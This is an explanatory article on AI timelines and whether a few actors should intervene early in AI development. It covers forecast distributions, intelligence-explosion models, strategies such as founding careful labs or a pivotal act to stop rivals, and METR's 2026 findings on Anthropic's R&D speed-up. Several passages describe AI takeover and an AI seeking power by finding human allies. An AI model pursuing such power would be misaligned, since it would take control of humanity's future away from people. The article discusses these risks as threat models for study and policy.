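# Do short AI timelines justify early, concentrated intervention in AI development?

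## What is being proposed, and what does "short timelines" mean?

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much a few actors should do, and how soon, given that AI may rival human experts within a few years. Some think a modest effort can still change how the technology turns out, but only for the next few years, so a few donors, researchers, companies or governments should commit now rather than wait for wider agreement. Critics answer that the forecasts are extreme, that nobody has been able to check them against events, and that leaving large decisions to a few people is itself dangerous.

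Both sides can point to recent work. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, if it could keep only one group. Earlier that year, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found no resolved forecasts to judge the field's methods against, and little independent checking of its influential models.

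### What would arrive

Strong AI is an umbrella term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The term is broad because forecasters use different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of the more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Some survey questions are about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A stricter standard, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

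The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the difference between a machine being able to do a job and employers installing it. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into products and from its measurable effects on the economy or on security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

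Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives rough markers for it: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because any results that come after it are likely to be badly disrupted, so most plans need to work before then.

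### How to read a timeline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually reduce it to a single year, which causes much confusion.

For example, at the end of 2026 a forecaster might take 100 lottery tickets and write on each a year in which strong AI could first arrive, giving more tickets to the more likely years.

| Year of arrival | Tickets | Running total |
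|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 10 |
| 2028 | 16 | 26 |
| 2029 | 13 | 39 |
| 2030 | 10 | 49 |
| 2031 | 8 | 57 |
| 2032 | 6 | 63 |
| 2033–2036 | 13 | 76 |
| 2037–2046 | 12 | 88 |
| After 2046, or never | 12 | 100 |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. Yet only 26 of the 100 tickets carry that year or an earlier one, so the forecaster sees a 74% chance that strong AI will not have arrived by the end of 2028. Most of the tickets fall after the mode because the distribution has a long right tail, with little time before the peak and decades after it. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in early 2031. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the tickets, runs from the end of 2027 to some date after 2046.

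If 2028 ends without strong AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the 26 tickets for 2027 and 2028 are discarded. Half of the remaining 74 are dated 2032 or earlier, so the end of 2032 becomes the new median. The median was about four years away at the end of 2026, and two years later it is still about four years away, although the forecaster has not changed any opinions. A median that slips in this way does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake, but it is not to the forecaster's credit either. Anyone judging a track record has to look at how much probability the forecaster had put on the years that passed without strong AI.

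Real forecasts have much the same shape. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known forecasters predicting early dates, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything. According to Forethought, it peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. (He and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier.) Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord thinks a policy maker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. He admits that this understates how informative the distribution is, but considers it a better summary than "four years".

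Newspapers have confused these numbers. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. When they released a new model months later, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland objects that the reporters had compared an old mode with new figures based on medians. Part of the reported delay therefore came from the change of statistic, but part was real, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

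Someone with short timelines thinks that strong AI will probably arrive within about five years. The forecaster with the lottery tickets just qualifies, with 57 of them dated 2031 or earlier, which leaves a 43% chance that strong AI takes longer or never arrives. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which is what many sceptics now expect. Some writers use a tighter cut-off, such as the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027 in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

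### Why the date is thought to matter

How much is at stake depends on what follows AGI as well as when it arrives. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree widely about what happens next. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most AI research and progress becomes rapid because better systems do the research that produces still better ones. In the fastest version, this leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow soon after. In a slower version, it takes years because machines must also automate physical work, including chip production. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or merely to keep up its old pace.

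This disagreement matters because if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate all other actors. Such rapid progress would also raise the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

Leverage is the expected good that a given effort does if strong AI arrives at a given time. It is separate from the probability of that arrival time, and a planner has to multiply the two. A scenario with a 20% chance deserves as much attention as one with an 80% chance if the same effort does four times as much good in it. Replying to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Broad Timelines*, one commenter argues along these lines that most people should focus on early arrival because it is more neglected, riskier and easier to plan for. The Forethought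 researchers answer that later arrival gives people time to gather money and knowledge, and that the balance depends on who is acting and their goals.

### Four forms of intervention

Early, concentrated intervention means that a few actors act before the uncertainty resolves and commit a lot of money, labour or power to changing how AI is developed. Four rather different proposals fit that description.

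The mildest proposal is for a small community to commit its money and labour now. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal to individual givers, a dollar spent that year could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not, because elections pass and new organisations take years to earn trust. Large sums from AI wealth were on the way, it says, but might come too late. It argues that if timelines are short, giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. Nobody outside the group has to consent, but the effects may still be hard to undo. The same appeal says that the first people to frame a debate set the terms for everyone after them, and counts this as an advantage.

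Safety-minded people can also found or join a leading AI company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the obvious example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices, leaving overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He concedes that being in the lead strengthens this effect but also speeds up the whole field. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful staff at an otherwise careless developer could substantially reduce the risk it poses. The people most worried about AI have long disagreed about this strategy. An earlier list of interventions, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, included "successful-but-careful AI projects" but noted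 that many of its readers assumed such projects did net harm.

A far more drastic proposal is for one company or state to build very capable AI first and then stop anyone else from building a dangerous version, perhaps through a single forceful step known as a pivotal act. This needs something like a decisive strategic advantage, so it makes sense only if progress after strong AI is fast enough to turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. A leader could also use its lead to pause and make its own systems safer, but that wouldn't stop its rivals and is closer to the careful-company strategy.

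The remaining form is pacing by a few firms or governments, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it entirely. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself (Fortune, 2026). Their statement, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everybody slowed.

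How concentrated this last form is depends on how many parties take part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps. Anthropic could take the first alone by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second needs AI companies in democracies to agree on limits, probably with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. The third would bring in authoritarian governments too. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone somewhat further by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to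 letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning.

| Form | Who acts | How many must agree | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing money and labour now | Donors, researchers, small organisations | Only those who give or work | Easy to stop, though the money is gone |
| Founding or joining a leading company | A few founders, or single employees | Founders and investors, or one employer | An employee can resign; a company cannot take back its push to the race |
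| Using a lead to stop the others | One company or state | Nobody else | Hardly at all |
| Slowing development | A few firms or governments | From one firm, for a brief delay, to nearly every leading developer | Easily, and any party may restart |

Agreement is hard to reach, but it would allow more time for safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks strategies by how much political will each requires. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work and a controlled transition. If the US government secured a lead, there would be one to three years, and a leading company that used up its own lead would have two to nine months. Lower in the ranking, where a company gives safety work hardly any support, a small team inside it has to work with limited computing power.

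The four forms should be judged separately because they rest on different premises and fail in different ways. If strong AI turns out to be twenty years away, early donors will have lost the growth their money would have earned, which is regrettable but not disastrous. Participants in a slowdown will have delayed some benefits but can speed up again. The founders of a careful company may have sped up the development they feared, and an actor that seized control over its rivals may still have that control.

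The forms of intervention can also work against one another, since a new company at the frontier adds another party that must agree before anyone slows down. An early date doesn't favour any one form either. In the donors' appeal, the possibility of short timelines is a reason for sympathetic people to spend faster. Lifland and colleagues, who expect their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which would require the consent of a great many people.

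## Why would a small group that acts early have so much influence?

The argument for acting early joins several claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Strong AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Few people are preparing for it.
3. Early choices about who leads, how developers train their systems and which rules exist will be hard to reverse.
4. Once AI does most AI research, progress may become too fast for late responses to work.
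5. Therefore, effort now buys more than the same effort later.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-supported statement of the opening claim. Its 22 authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that take people months. This forecast covers only AI research, which is narrower than strong AI, but the claim about speed depends mainly on AI research.

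### Few people are preparing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays, in June 2024. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of university slides on the essays, opens with his estimate that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood what was coming.

In a small field, each newcomer has more influence, and a handful of people can inform everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give space law as an example, because there may be only a small community of experts to convince. They also suggest that machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, though this threat becomes much weaker once AI can do the researchers' jobs.

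The claim holds less well now than it did in 2024, because awareness inside the industry is no longer rare. More than 1,200 AI company employees have asked the US government for tools to slow development. But preparation is still lacking. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must report.

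Aschenbrenner expected the scarcity to end. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he recalls that almost nobody in the United States took Covid seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. His other precedent is the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research at first, and the full-scale American effort began in December 1941. If AI follows this pattern, people who see it coming will have a few years in which hardly anyone competes with them for influence, and then governments will get involved with far more money.

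### What has to come first

Money spent later can make up for a slow start unless some matters have already been settled. One obvious reply is to make sure that the first superintelligent AI does what people want and then let it solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems. For example, searching by hand for new drugs today will achieve little if AI is about to transform drug discovery. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, apart from training a few experts.

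Other problems will arise before AI can help solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and that group would then own the wiser system that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of AI takeover, because an AI-assisted coup is easier when people who already hold some power want it to succeed.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years, which shows that early rules can last, though not that they usually do. Politicians serve for years and companies take months or years to replace a chief executive, so whoever is in charge when progress speeds up will probably remain in charge through the critical period. The rules that developers write for how today's models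 behave may also carry over to much more powerful ones. For example, if a President gives an order that may conflict with the US Constitution, a system trained to respect both needs some way to decide what to do.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of being first to superintelligence and controlling everything afterwards. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival has a similar reason to share, but once either country has won, the winner no longer has a reason to agree.

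These examples make a good case for acting early but a weaker one for leaving the action to a few people. A treaty needs many signatures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries. A small group could start such efforts but couldn't complete them alone.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The claim about speed depends on a loop:

1. AI systems do research on how to build better AI.
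2. The research improves the software, so the next systems are more capable or cheaper to run.
3. The company runs those systems on the chips it already has, which gives it a larger or better research workforce.
4. That workforce does more research, and the loop starts again.

AI development is already partly automated. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, a single leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

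*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI improves chip designs and chip production. Software matters most in the near term because a company can start using better software almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

A feedback loop does not always lead to an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier. Better photocopiers therefore helped people make better photocopiers, but the effect was tiny and soon died away.

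What decides the matter is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *C* be the total research effort to date, and let *S* be the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. Economists call the relation between them the returns to research effort, *r*. If *C* doubles, *S* doubles *r* times, so *S* is proportional to *C* raised to the power *r*. Once AI does all the research, *C* grows at a rate proportional to *S*, and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three go as follows:

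| Returns (*r*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress slows if the value is below 1, keeps a constant pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration. That limit may be distant, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

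*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a table of published estimates of *r*, with central values between about 0.8 and 4. The lowest comes from computer chess, and one for language models is 1.89. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates of *r* come from narrow fields and short periods, and a small error can switch the forecast between accelerating and fading progress.

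### Would more AI labour bring more results?

The simple loop assumes that enough weak researchers can match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task, from progress in efficiency, which lets it do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already handles.

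Neither automating every research task nor making AI more efficient is enough alone. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work and no other task can substitute for theirs. Even if AI did the rest instantly and all the human researchers moved to that tenth, research would go at most ten times faster. If AI could attempt every task but never became more efficient, the company would just be spreading the same computing power across more tasks.

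Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion are λη > β for efficiency and λμ > (1 − σ)β for capability. Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much parallel researchers add despite duplicating one another's work. Efficiency improves at a rate set by η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks at a rate set by μ. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

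Using recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The efficiency estimate means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required factor of 2. He then varied the inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulations, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges only span the published evidence. His more useful finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

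Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The researchers also need computing power for experiments, and this may be the most serious obstacle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled the relation between researchers and computing power in two ways. In the first model, researchers could largely make up for a lack of computing power. In the second, which allowed for experiments that grow along with the largest systems, they could hardly do so at all.

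If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, then doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises output by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill made this kind of adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which cut the returns to about a third of their earlier value and put them below 1. They propose experiments to settle the question, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers.

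Defenders of the loop have three main replies. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve those predictions. A company can also keep improving an existing model after its main training, which avoids some of the delay from training runs that may last three months or more. Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if experiments are the scarce resource, AI will do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose and analyse them.

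All three make a large acceleration more plausible than a runaway one. Davidson and Houlden reach a similar middle position in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), though they admit that their results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

The wider case for rapid technological change already allows for diminishing returns. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which has no software feedback loop, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They calculate that this would bring a little over 300 years of technological progress in ten years, only about thirty times the usual pace. They accept that physical experiments and equipment would slow progress further, but doubt that it would fall below a century's worth in the decade.

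The argument for acting early depends on AI advancing faster than people can respond, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, and its meeting on the first Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

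### From a lead to dominance

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fast loop could also turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises his reasoning. Leading projects in the past were typically months or a few years ahead of the next. A follower that close soon has much the same technology when progress is slow, but if progress accelerates, it may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

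Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If AI progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, openly available models would be behind by the equivalent of more than three years of progress at today's pace.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in a guest section of Grace's summary. He says that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely, and that a small group with a better tool still does less research than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

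Christiano's figure depends on the budget. A company with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same total. Leading AI companies are now investing more, relative to the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so his billion-dollar team no longer resembles the leading developer. Such a company is a small group only in that few people run it. Bostrom made a related distinction between how many people work on a project and how many control it.

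In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that even gradual progress could produce such dominance. He draws on historical cases and calls this one argument among many. Readers of Grace's summary debated the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards. Some replied that disease and local allies explained much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI seeking power could find local allies too.

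A private company would also have to contend with governments, which have armies. Christiano thinks an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take everyone else's. Aschenbrenner also expects the state to step in, and predicted that a US government project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

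He argues for the project partly because start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and commercial competition would push them to neglect safety. He also fears that a chief executive who had replaced the company's staff with AI could overthrow the government without any employee's help. He thinks ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he expects a period that he compares to fighting a war. He calls his main claim a prediction and says that if the project is inevitable, it is better to start early, because officials would need a couple of years to improve security and learn the subject. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has since proposed seven safety features for such a project.

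A state, or a company backed by one, could therefore more plausibly gain a decisive advantage than a small private group could. The leader would also have to keep its advances from leaking, which Aschenbrenner considers hopeless under the security that private labs had in 2024.

### Which claims does each plan need?

The four forms of intervention draw on different parts of the argument.

| Form | What it needs most | What would undercut it |
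|---|---|---|
| Committing money and labour now | Few people are preparing, and some opportunities close | Later money could buy the same things |
| Founding or joining a leading company | Early choices about who leads are hard to reverse | Rivals catch up easily, or a government takes over |
| Using a lead to stop the others | Progress becomes extremely fast and secrets stay secret | Bottlenecks, espionage or seizure by the state |
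| Slowing development | Progress outruns institutions | AI advances slowly enough for ordinary regulation |

Only a plan to stop all rivals depends on the extreme version of the feedback loop. A slowdown requires a milder version, and the shortage of informed people doesn't help it, because it depends on persuading many of them to agree. Early donors could be right to give early even if the loop fades, as long as their money buys something that later donors cannot.

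The arrival of strong AI within a few years is the only premise that is purely a claim about dates. The premise that few people are preparing describes the present, and it may stop being true long before strong AI exists. The claims about irreversible choices and excessive speed concern the period around when AI can do AI research, and they would still hold if that happened in 2058. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no firm date. They think an intelligence explosion will probably happen this century and could well start in the next ten years.

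The case for acting now rather than later depends on when strong AI will arrive. If it is thirty years away, most preparations for it could wait until the 2040s. The exceptions are those with their own deadlines, such as the agreements on outer space that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to reach by about 2027.

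## How soon do forecasters now expect strong AI?

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts for strong AI earlier, mostly because of one report by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If they are right, the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI is already having a large effect.

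### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not try those models itself.

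The published estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, which left out the newest of the unreleased models, was about 1.7 times.

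METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When the team added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. Given these uncertainties, METR would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3.

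A year of data can also be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This also fits quite well, and it would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, its later progress looks faster by comparison than it was.

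Earlier, in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they don't easily explain a change that came a year later.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the change. It is much less sure how much AI contributed. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant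 contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said that the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, could help other developers speed up. A published graph supports the 1.9 figure, but readers must largely take METR's word for the 80% figure.

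There is some reason to trust it. In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is not independent confirmation, since all the figures come from inside one company.

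### Why doubling the pace is harder than it sounds

Doubling researchers' productivity, like doubling their number, would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling to the speed-up in labour that it would require:

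1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (The figure is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.)
2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra puts the required speed-up at 4 to 9 times.
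3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the required speed-up may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of about 12 times in October, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the employees answered with emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treated their answers as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that ten quick experiments may still produce nothing worth keeping.

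The second step also assumes something about how far labour can make up for scarce computing power, a point on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ. If labour could hardly make up for it, even an enormous speed-up of the researchers would not have doubled the pace. METR's findings are therefore evidence against the most severe version of the computing bottleneck, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration.

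Cotra calculates that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days after METR's report. It first separated AI's contribution from everything else, and estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Rough arithmetic gives the same figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it adds 0.72, for a total of about 1.7.

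In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress this much until around April 2027, so on METR's figures the real world is about five months ahead. Less than three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive modelled forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, before METR's report, sets out the group's simplest method for turning a pace of progress into a date. The method forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that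 the gain was doubling every five months.

The gain is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The answer is only as good as the three inputs. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up, from an earlier METR study whose results METR itself thought were biased downwards. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at 4 on average. The trend in the staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Putting these values into the same formula one at a time moves the date by years:

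| Current speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

In November the group applied several extrapolations of this kind to its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. SAR is harder to reach because the AI must also have research taste, meaning good judgement about what to investigate, how to design experiments and what the results mean.

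| What the method extends into the future | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence because they are not independent: they draw heavily on data from the same company. Most of them also leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, and including it would make their dates earlier.

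The group's full model does include that acceleration. It simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the current level of research taste. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged but kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those futures, SAR arrives by February 2027.

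Under the most aggressive of the August forecasts, fewer than 40 in 1,000 simulated futures would have reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The filter keeps only those futures, in which research taste is typically already high, and the February date comes from them. That date is a sound estimate if the model was right and the world turned out to be one of its fastest cases. If the model was wrong, there is no particular reason to trust the futures that happen to match one observation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that pass the first filter.

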